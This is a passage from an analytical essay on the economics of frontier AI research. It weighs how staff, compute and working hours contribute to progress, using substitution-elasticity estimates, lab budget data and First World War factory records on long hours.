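If the return is 1, a lasting doubling of all inputs would eventually make efficiency twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but research would not necessarily go twice as fast the whole time. In Jones's equation the return is λ/β, so it combines the penalty for crowding with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A return of 1 could come from λ and β both being 1, or both being 0.5.

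The return to research shows how large the eventual gain will be, while λ largely determines how much of it arrives in time for the next model. If efficiency is already tripling every year and both exponents are 1, doubling the inputs doubles the speed of research at once, and half of the eventual gain arrives within about eight months. If both exponents are instead 0.5, research at first goes only 1.41 times as fast, and half of the gain takes about 17 months.

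Cunningham and colleagues measure research inputs by combining researchers, research compute and the computing power that runs AI agents, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. Staff numbers grow an estimated two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues round both to threefold, so the weights do not affect the combined growth rate.

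Some of the gain comes from chips, so it shouldn't all be attributed to staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labs divide their money sensibly, that share is also the elasticity of research effort with respect to staff. Doubling the staff alone would then raise research effort by about 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26) and, with a return of 1, would eventually raise efficiency by the same amount.

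The answer also depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency one uses. Keeping the growth of inputs at threefold, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect give the following returns:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Eventual effect of doubling all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 1.3 times |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
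| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 2.2 times |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 4.3 times |

The estimates for the whole process suit the question better, because the labs' staff and chips also work on post-training. Comparing all the inputs with progress in pretraining alone makes research look less productive than it is. That is a reason to think the return is above 1, but the two estimates for the whole process differ so widely that we can't infer much from them about how much higher it is.

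The input figures also have errors. The staff counts include people in sales and support, and Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish numbers by seniority and type of work. This may not matter much at Anthropic, where technical staff have grown nearly as fast as total staff. A larger problem is that labs have recently begun using far more computing power for AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Inputs have therefore probably grown more than threefold recently, while the efficiency estimate dates from 2024.

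The estimate also combines efficiency figures for the whole industry with staff figures from a few fast-growing companies, which hired many of their people from elsewhere in the industry. The number of people doing this research worldwide has almost certainly grown more slowly than Anthropic has. If so, the field's inputs have grown by less than threefold and its return is higher than 1.

With λ equal to 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β imply a return of about 5 for Moore's law and about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole, so AI falls in between. The outputs are measured in very different units, such as transistor counts and national productivity, so the ranking is weak evidence of which kind of research is harder. But with a return of 1, efficiency can keep tripling each year only if inputs also keep tripling.

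Anthropic can't keep increasing its staff 2.7-fold a year for long. At that rate, it would have more than 100,000 employees by autumn 2029. Well before then, it would have to rely on more compute and better AI agents, or accept slower progress.

### The case for small teams

Some lab leaders think that adding people can make a company slower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the density of talent matters more than the total amount. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a hypothetical company of 100 brilliant, committed people with one of 1,000, in which 200 are just as good and the other 800 come at random from large technology firms. He favoured the smaller company, arguing that people work differently when everyone around them is excellent. When Meta cut its AI staff in 2025, its managers also said that smaller teams would make decisions faster.

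The larger company has twice as many brilliant people, so it can make slower progress only if the other 800 employees slow them down. With λ = 0.5, the 200 working alone would be 1.41 times as fast as the 100, so the other 800 would have to reduce their speed by more than 29 percent for the smaller company to be faster. There are four ordinary employees for each brilliant one, so spending three hours a week helping each of them would take up 30 percent of a brilliant employee's 40-hour week. That is plausible, but it assumes that the 800 contribute nothing useful in return.

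The argument is stronger when money is limited. For the same payroll, a lab could hire 100 people, or 1,000 at a tenth of the pay. If ability multiplies a team's speed directly and λ is 0.5, the smaller team is faster as long as its members are on average more than 3.2 times as productive. If λ is 1, they would have to be more than ten times as productive. The case for a few expensive people therefore depends on both how good they are and how much crowding slows a large staff.

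The findings on star scientists give the argument some support, since working with an exceptional person seems to raise other people's output. The early history of the labs also supports it. Anthropic started 2023 with 85 people and released models that competed with those of much larger organisations. But its founders had already built large models at OpenAI, so the small team was fast partly because of knowledge that a larger organisation had paid to develop.

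Anthropic later increased its technical staff about fivefold, between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its managers probably would not have hired so many people if they believed that doing so would slow the company down. But some of the new staff build products rather than models, and Amodei's argument concerns the quality of recruits more than their number, so a lab could accept it and still hire everyone who meets a high standard. Telling candidates that they will join a small elite is also a good way to recruit them.

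Hiring can make sense even when it makes each person less productive. With λ = 0.5, five times the technical staff would work 2.2 times as fast, or 2.3 times as fast if better tools also slightly raised the constant in Jones's equation. Output per person would fall by more than half in either case. A company that expects to earn billions from releasing a better model a few months early may readily accept that drop. The labs' hiring is good evidence that their managers think λ is above zero, but they would probably hire heavily whether it was 0.3 or 0.8.

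## Is computing power or research staff the tighter limit?

A lab needs both chips and good ideas for experiments, so adding researchers or chips helps little when the other is in short supply. Labs that disclose their costs spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that compute is the tighter limit today. It is much less clear to what extent a lab could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more or better researchers.

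### What researchers say

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents cited talent more often than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they took up. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. But those who used the most compute worried more about running short of it and more often made it their top budget priority. Frontier labs use more compute than anyone, so their researchers would probably have answered similarly.

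In March 2024, Forethought asked five interviewees to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would increase research labour 900-fold, while compute kept growing only at its recent rate. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would then be the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for chips.

Forethought summarises the researchers' estimates as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up in progress. One researcher, near the bottom of that range, expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while another, at the top, expected 60 years of progress in three. Two others disagreed about whether the gain would last. One expected three years of progress in less than four months, but ten years of progress in three or four years. The other expected three years of progress to take one year, and ten years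 of progress to take one or two. Even a 20-fold gain is small beside a 900-fold increase in labour. It corresponds to an average elasticity of 0.44, and a twofold gain corresponds to 0.10.

The survey and the interviews are largely compatible. CSET asked people in universities and companies about their own projects, where some extra money might pay for another colleague. Forethought asked about so much extra labour that almost any other input would become scarce. It also found its five interviewees through its own professional contacts, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Both sets of answers are now old. AI agents write much of the labs' code today, so small experiments are probably delayed less by programming and more by waits for chips than they were in early 2024.

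### How far staff can replace compute

Careful researchers get more out of the same chips. Suppose eight in ten experiments fail, and staff learn to spot the failures halfway through. Stopping those runs early cuts the average computing time per experiment by 40 percent, so the same chips can run 1.67 times as many experiments. Staff can also fix subtle bugs before a run starts, or find the smallest model that will answer the question. Forethought's interviewees disagreed widely about the size of such savings. One thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 percent, while another thought it would make that part ten times as fast.

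Whitfill and Wu describe the trade-off with a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ × (compute)^r + (1 − γ) × (staff)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If both inputs start at 1, the weight γ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at that point, and 1 − γ is the elasticity with respect to staff. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how these two elasticities change when one input outgrows the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes (compute)^γ × (staff)^(1−γ), and the two elasticities stay constant.

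Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and nothing is lost to crowding (λ = 1). If σ is 0.5, then r is −1. Doubling the staff makes the sum in the brackets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and research effort rises to 1/0.75, or 1.33 times its old level. Other cases work in the same way:

| σ | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | 900 times the staff | Ceiling with unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
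| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 1.40 times | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 30 times | None |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 4.3 times | 240 times | None |

A lab can learn little from ordinary hiring about how well researchers substitute for chips. Doubling its staff speeds up its research by 33 percent to 46 percent across the range from poor to very good substitution. Adding 30 percent to its staff narrows the range to between 13.0 and 14.5 percent, a difference too small for any lab to measure in its own research speed. Managers could therefore hire for years without learning which case applies to them, though they could still plan next year's hiring quite well.

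The cases differ greatly when staff increase tenfold or more. With λ = 1 and equal weights, the interviewees' estimates of 2 to 20 times match values of σ from 0.5 to about 0.93, so all of them would expect a ceiling. But if λ were 0.5, the same estimates would match values of σ from about 0.7 to more than 2. A researcher who expects a small gain may think that computing power would limit progress, or that 900 times as many colleagues would get in one another's way.

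### What budgets imply

The weights are easier to estimate than σ because, as Cunningham and colleagues show, an input's share of a sensibly divided budget equals its elasticity. Suppose a lab spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on staff, and 1 percent more of either would raise research effort by 0.5 percent. The extra compute would cost $700,000 and the extra staff $300,000, so the lab would do better to move money from compute to staff. If the elasticities were instead 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for staff, it would have no reason to change the split.

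Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to publish their costs when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI collected the figures from their prospectuses. The OpenAI figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
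| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1 billion | $700 million | 59% |

The Chinese compute figures include final training runs, which makes compute's share look larger, but the staff figures include people outside research, which makes that share look smaller. The OpenAI staff figure covers only salaries. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, added stock awards and used a broader measure of research compute, compute's share at OpenAI rose from 59 to about 75 percent.

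Anthropic has not published a matching split. By Epoch AI's figures, it spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and about $2.9 billion on everything other than compute, so compute was at least 59 percent of its research and development spending. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was about 66 to 78 percent, if between one-third and 60 percent of its compute and infrastructure spending went to research and development.

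These budgets suggest an elasticity of around 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for staff. Doubling staff alone would then raise research effort by 18 to 26 percent as σ goes from 0.5 to 2, and doubling compute alone would raise it by 54 to 66 percent. Compute is therefore the tighter limit when we compare equal percentage increases. But 1 percent more compute costs more than twice as much as 1 percent more staff. If the labs have divided their budgets well, another million dollars would raise research effort by the same amount whether they spent it on compute or staff.

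Labs may not be able to choose freely between staff and compute. If a lab has to raise everyone's pay by 1 percent to attract 1 percent more people, the extra staff cost twice their own pay. A lab that spends 30 percent of its money on staff would then be acting as if the elasticity for staff were 0.46, and staff would matter nearly as much as compute. A shortage of chips would bias the figures the other way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when labs choose badly, their budgets reveal what managers believe each input is worth.

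Managers evidently value compute highly. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But much of that will go to serving users, so the spending is weaker evidence of compute's value for research.

### Experiments take most of the research budget

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024, about $500 million of $5 billion. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest of each budget paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

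A lab that is short of research compute therefore can't free up much by shrinking its final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11 percent more money for compute on other projects. The gain for MiniMax would have been about 29 percent, but that figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

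Denain and Wu measure spending on computing rather than the number of calculations performed. Chips do less work per dollar during research because they sit idle while staff debug code, restart failed jobs or decide what to run next. Part of what looks like a shortage of chips may therefore be a shortage of people who can keep them running. If infrastructure staff raised the useful work done by research chips from 20 to 30 percent of capacity, the lab would gain as much as it would from buying 50 percent more of them.

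A lab behind the frontier can learn what works from papers, rumours and competitors' models, so it should also need fewer experiments and be able to devote more of its compute to final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Estimating σ from the labs' history

When chips become cheaper relative to people, a lab will use more chips per person. The further it shifts, the better chips must be at replacing people. In the formula above, a lab that minimises its costs follows this rule:

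ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, compute per researcher rises fourfold and takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, compute per researcher rises only 1.41-fold and its share of the budget falls.

Whitfill and Wu applied the rule to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one firm in one year. They allowed each firm its own constant and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method. This would make staff and compute very good substitutes.

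Research on larger models may need larger experiments, so they then divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-full-size experiments a lab could run. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

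The results differ because calculations have become cheaper while full-size experiments have become more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold, but a frontier training run uses a hundred times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a lab responds by spending a larger share of its money on compute, we can't tell why from its budget alone. It may be buying more compute because calculations are cheaper, which would mean that chips can replace people, or because it can't do without the more expensive experiments, which would mean that people can't replace chips.

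The second estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute at every lab, a ratio *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every lab in every year, so the data cannot show how labs respond when that number changes. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs in 2024, though much of the difference between the two ratios probably comes from what each source counts as training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate, because the formula's constant would absorb it, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that an error that changed over time could badly distort it.

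Their other data are rough too. The staff counts include everyone the firms employed, such as salespeople. Financial statements gave average pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but for the other firms and years Whitfill and Wu relied on sources such as job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each firm was using. They tested the results by changing the data in several ways:

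| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as similar to the main ones, but the last row differs. It accounts for better algorithms, which let researchers do more with each calculation and so lower the effective price of compute below what chip prices alone would imply. With that reasonable change, σ falls from 2.58 to slightly below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

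### The dispute over a ceiling

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and physical capital in other industries, and one estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if σ were similar for AI research, the research could never go more than about six times as fast as now without more compute. The range of economists' estimates gives ceilings from 2 to about 100 times the present speed.

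Davidson thinks the ceiling for AI research is higher than most of these. In the manufacturing studies, labour per unit of capital typically varies by only a factor of two, so they are a poor guide to a hundredfold change. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. And a lab with plenty of staff but few chips could eventually reorganise its research around methods that need little compute. Davidson concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher.

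The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, the ceiling on the speedup must be higher than two, and a lab could gain a great deal by hiring better researchers without buying more chips. But no lab could hire a staff that good, and eight guesses are weak evidence.

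In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a lab would lose if its staff were fewer and slower. They imagine an ordinary lab with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. A slow lab has the same total compute but only a week and 800 staff, none of them better than the ordinary lab's median. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary lab could match the slow lab's progress in a tenth of its year or less. A fast lab has 200,000 world-class staff and the equivalent of 50 years. Greenblatt argues that if going from the ordinary lab to the slow one slows progress by a factor of ten, going from the ordinary lab to the fast one should speed it up by at least as much, with a best guess of a factor of 20.

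The comparison allows for crowding by giving the fast lab 50 times the ordinary lab's staff and the slow lab a fifth of it. These two differences in staff have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

However, the argument assumes that multiplying a lab's staff by some number speeds up research as much as dividing it by that number slows research down, which is true in the formula only when σ is about 1. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, a lab that lost nine-tenths of its staff would be 5.5 times slower, but one with ten times the staff would be only 1.8 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland consider this possibility and compare it to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps.

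*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* questions whether AI research needs a narrow balance between computing power and research staff. Researchers now have more than ten million times as much compute as they did at the time of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. If the balance had to be narrow, such a large change should have made one of the two inputs nearly useless by now. A commenter on the paper's copy on the forum LessWrong replied that the scarce input is the number of experiments near the frontier, which has not grown in the same way.

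Davidson argues that this number has fallen over the past decade, and that progress should have slowed if it were the limit. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect support the claim that it has fallen. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates held at the same time, the number of full-size runs that the world's chips could support would fall by 18 to 34 percent a year.

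This is evidence against a very low σ for the field as a whole, but it isn't decisive. Growth in the number of researchers could have hidden the effect, and estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to rule out a modest slowdown. A single lab may also have kept its number of large experiments steady by raising its budget faster than its competitors did. A lab can rent chips from another company, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, but this doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, just as hiring a rival's researcher doesn't add to the supply of researchers.

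Which limit is getting tighter also depends on how compute is measured. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly limits how much the other can contribute. The world's stock of chips is probably growing faster than its supply of experienced researchers, so researchers are becoming the tighter limit if raw compute is the right measure. If the right measure is the number of full-size experiments that can be run, compute is becoming the tighter limit.

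### Ideas that need a large model

Compute can also limit progress after researchers have found a good idea, if the idea helps only in a large model. The gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between small and frontier models suggests that some ideas are like this.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 adds nothing unless the lab also gets more training compute. They do not suggest that AI works exactly like this, but they think Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that progress so far has favoured large models.

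Such a limit would not show up in an estimate of σ, which concerns the trade-off between staff and experimental compute. Researchers might find many improvements with small experiments and still have to wait for a larger cluster to benefit from them. A lab with more training compute than its competitors would get more out of the same ideas, and might also gain more from hiring the people who have them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, leaves a full account of compute's different roles to later work.

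### Lost scientists and bombed laboratories

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Both losses were sudden and unrelated to the universities' research. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared their effects in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

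On this evidence, people were the tighter limit and much harder to replace. Universities could rebuild a laboratory within years, but a department that had lost its best scientists found it harder to attract good successors. The same could happen to an AI lab that lost its leading researchers. But the size of the effects is a poor guide to frontier AI, because pretraining researchers depend on chips far more than mathematicians in the 1930s depended on buildings.

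### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a lab give its teams random amounts of staff and research compute and compare what they achieve. This would avoid a basic weakness of the historical data, in which successful labs gained people and chips at the same time. The experiment would be expensive, but a cheaper version would vary how much work AI agents do for each team instead of the number of people.

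Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and counting the improvements they find. They would also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most methods do, a lab can learn what it needs from small experiments, and compute is less of a limit than it seems. But this second test requires training runs at the frontier, which few organisations can afford.

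A lab could keep the cost down by taking compute away from some teams instead of giving more to others. With equal weights, a team with a tenth of its usual compute would work at 18 percent of its normal speed if σ is 0.5, 32 percent if σ is 1, and 43 percent if σ is 2. Differences that large might be visible even in noisy results. But a short trial could mislead, because the team could borrow findings from colleagues who kept their compute, or might need more time to adapt than the trial allowed.

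The easiest test is still to ask research managers how much they would gain from doubling staff, doubling compute, and doubling both. The formula implies that σ is below 1 if the product of the first two gains is smaller than the third, and above 1 if it is larger. This holds whatever the weights are and however much the lab loses to crowding.

Suppose a manager answers 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9 times. The first two multiply to 1.8, less than 1.9, so staff and compute are poor substitutes. If the manager had said 1.3 instead of 1.2, the product would have been 1.95, reversing the conclusion. Questions about tenfold changes would be less sensitive to small errors in the answers. With equal weights and λ = 1, the product would be 3.3 if σ is 0.5 and 19 if σ is 2, compared with 10 for increasing both. But few managers have seen a team's staff or compute change tenfold while the other stayed the same.

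## Can longer working hours take the place of more staff?

A lab that can't find enough experienced researchers can ask the ones it has to work longer. Many frontier labs and AI start-ups do this, though what their managers want is much better documented than how many hours people work. The most detailed research on hours and output comes from factories. It suggests that going from 45 to 60 hours a week raises output by about a quarter, and going beyond 60 adds very little.

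### What managers ask for and what people work

In a February 2025 memo to staff working on Google's Gemini models, company co-founder Sergey Brin recommended coming to the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025). He based the figure on personal experience and warned that people who work much longer may burn out or become less creative, according to AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025). Brin also complained that some staff worked less than 60 hours, so the memo is weak evidence of how long the team actually worked.

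The "996" schedule runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours. According to Royle's *Despite China's 996 culture* (2026), Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com have all partly credited it for their success. China ruled mandatory 72-hour weeks illegal in 2021, after several workers died, but some start-ups in San Francisco have since adopted them. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) describes one that advertised an on-site job, seven days a week, with free housing. *The 996 Question*, from the job-board blog Fast AI Jobs, counted 1,338 AI start-up postings that state such hours, but notes that a company can run a brutal schedule without advertising it.

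Reports of actual hours come mostly from interviews. In *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. A 100-hour week means more than 14 hours a day with no day off. Only a fairly small group works these hours, and many of them are improving core models or turning new abilities into products. Their busiest periods come while they are working on a model or product. Many said they were worn down but worked this way by choice.

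TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* summarises similar accounts that the BBC published in August 2026. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they can work more than 90 hours a week during major development pushes, which can last for weeks. A former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks there, and now works 50 to 60 at a start-up, except during its busiest periods. InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026), which also draws on the BBC's reporting, gives 50 to 60 hours as the usual week at OpenAI itself. A few interviews can't show which figure is closer to the average.

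The closest thing to a measurement comes from Ramp (2025), a corporate card company, which found a sharp rise in Saturday spending on restaurants, delivery and catering in San Francisco. Ramp's economist told Quartz that there was no such rise in New York, Los Angeles, Austin or Miami. This is good evidence that more people in San Francisco are working on Saturdays. But Ramp's customers lean towards technology, the rise extends beyond technology firms, and the spending data don't show how long people worked or what they got done.

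By contrast, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told staff that the company generally does no overtime, because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek attempts very few things. He said assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and the rest is theirs to use as they like. This is the founder's own description, and nobody has published DeepSeek's hours either.

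### Why a lab might prefer hours to hires

A firm has to recruit, train and supervise each employee, and much the same costs arise however long that person works. Economists have long recognised that these fixed costs encourage firms to lengthen the working week. They are especially high at a frontier lab, where beginners' mistakes are expensive. Having existing staff work longer also adds labour immediately, without increasing the number of people who have to keep one another informed.

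Longer hours can also cost less than hiring. At Anthropic's average pay of nearly $1.3 million a year, 23 more employees would cost about $30 million. A lab could instead give each of 100 existing researchers a $200,000 bonus for working longer, for a total of $20 million.

Some jobs are also hard to divide. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that post-training leads now have to keep far more technical detail in their heads than when ChatGPT came out. Lambert moves between problems and tries to predict what will delay the next stage. If two people shared that job, each would have to learn most of what the other knew.

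A smaller team also has fewer people who could take its methods to a rival, but longer hours can cancel this advantage by making people more likely to leave. If 10 percent of staff leave each year, a team of 123 loses about 12 people. A team of 100 working longer hours loses fewer only if its departure rate stays below 12.3 percent.

### The evidence from munitions factories

During the First World War, British munitions factories commonly worked men for 70 to 90 hours a week, and the government appointed investigators to study the effects. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, re-analysed their records. The main data cover about 210 men, women and youths doing four jobs in one large factory, with 122 weekly observations of average hours and output, mostly from 1916. Weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 because of military demand, holidays, illness and shortages of material.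 The factory paid most workers by the piece, so it kept a careful count of what they made.

Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week. Beyond that, each additional hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers made roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70. If H is weekly hours, Pencavel's curve above 49 hours is:

output = output at 49 hours + 126.1 × (H − 49) − 4.53 × (H − 49)²

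Below 49 hours, each hour adds 126.1 units. Going from 45 to 49 hours therefore adds about 500 units, and going from 49 to 60 adds about 840. Without fatigue, the second step would have added nearly 1,400. The total gain of about 1,340 is 23 percent of output at 45 hours, which was roughly 5,850. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Weekly hours | Output compared with 45 hours | Hires at 45 hours needed to match it, for a team of 100 | Value of a further hour, compared with an hour below 49 |
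|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% more | 11 | 93% |
| 55 | 19% more | 19 | 57% |
| 60 | 23% more | 23 | 21% |
| 63 | 24% more | 24 | About zero |
| 70 | 20% more | 20 | Below zero |

A team of 100 that goes from 45 to 60 hours a week produces as much as 123 people working 45 hours. The existing team works 1,500 extra hours a week to achieve this, while 23 recruits would need to work only 1,035. This assumes that recruits are as good as the current staff and that a larger team loses nothing to crowding. If λ were 0.75 for hires and longer hours caused no crowding, it would take about 32 recruits to match the gain. The true number would probably be between 23 and 32, because people who work longer also repeat some of their colleagues' work.

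The 23 percent gain from a 60-hour week is uncertain. Pencavel also fitted a simpler curve to the weeks of 49 hours or more, in which output rises by only 0.17 percent for each 1 percent increase in hours. If this curve replaced the main one from 49 hours up, the gain would fall to about 13 percent. A separate set of records, for 43 women who did some of the heaviest work, shows no slowdown, though most of these women worked fewer than 49 hours.

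Days off also matter, since people produced about 10 percent less when they worked the same number of hours without a day of rest. Pencavel's figures, with Sunday work counted separately, imply that 60 hours over six days yield a little over a quarter more output than 45 hours, while 60 hours over seven days yield only about 14 percent more. A lab that wants 60 hours a week from its staff should therefore try hard to leave them a free day.

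The records probably understate the harm from long hours, because people too ill to work do not appear in them. A later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), argues that a long week can also leave too little time to recover and so reduce output in the following weeks. The records include few observations above 63 hours, so the fall in output at 70 hours is less certain than the flattening before it. The data cannot show what happens in a 90-hour week, but they give no reason to expect much output from the last 30 hours.

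### From factories to research

Research output is much harder to measure than shell production. One good idea may be worth more than a year of routine experiments, and a lab may not learn for months whether a result holds in a large model. Factory output also doesn't measure how well people choose what to work on. There seem to be no published records that link AI researchers' hours to their results, so any estimate of how longer hours affect research has to be extrapolated from other kinds of work.

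Hospital work is closer to research, because nurses and doctors have to exercise judgment. Pencavel cites a study in which nurses were significantly more likely to make errors when they worked shifts of more than 12 hours or weeks of more than 40 hours. Another found that medical interns had more car crashes after extended shifts. In a study of more than 10,000 American workers, injury rates were 37 percent higher among people who worked at least 12 hours a day and 23 percent higher among those who worked at least 60 hours a week. A 996 schedule meets both conditions. But these studies measured errors and accidents, not how much useful work people did in the extra hours.

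If a tired engineer fails to notice for 12 hours that a run like Microsoft AI's has gone wrong, the lab loses almost 100,000 GPU-hours. According to Olson and Bobrowsky, labs already reduce this risk by having staff take short turns in charge of watching a model's outputs. A rota of rested people is probably safer than one expert who stays awake, but it needs more people who know what to look for.

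Fatigue may also damage research taste. Lambert finds that overwork makes approaches narrower and less creative, and technical dead ends harder to spot. This is one person's experience, but even a small loss of judgment could matter because longer hours add only labour. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to staff is about 0.3, as the labs' budgets suggest, 23 percent more labour raises research effort by only about 6 percent when compute stays fixed. Hiring 23 people would have the same limitation. But if the longer week also led tired people to choose worse experiments, making the average one 6 percent less valuable, the gain would disappear.

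Long hours are more useful when they shorten the gaps between experiments. If a run finishes at 8 p.m. on Saturday, a researcher who is still at work can read the result and start the next run that evening. If nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the project loses 37 hours. However, one person can check results for several colleagues, and AI agents can start some experiments overnight, so this is a reason for someone, rather than everyone, to be available at weekends.

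Some people leave because they can't keep up the pace. 凤凰网 reports that when Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, she told colleagues she could no longer work at the pace a start-up requires and had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She did not name an illness, and one case is not enough to tell how many departures are due to long hours.

Shorter weeks would not remove every source of strain either. According to the South Korean newspaper 전자신문, the *Financial Times* found that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave for mental health reasons. The article linked the strain to studying the dangers of AI.

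### The case for long hours

Defenders of long hours argue that AI companies are in a race, and that a company a few months late can lose the market. The investor Harry Stebbings said in 2025 that winning now requires working seven days a week. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, finds it strange to think that anyone could build something great in 38 hours a week. Lambert, who is much more worried about burnout, agrees that half-hearted work on a general language model spends a lot of money on something no one will use.

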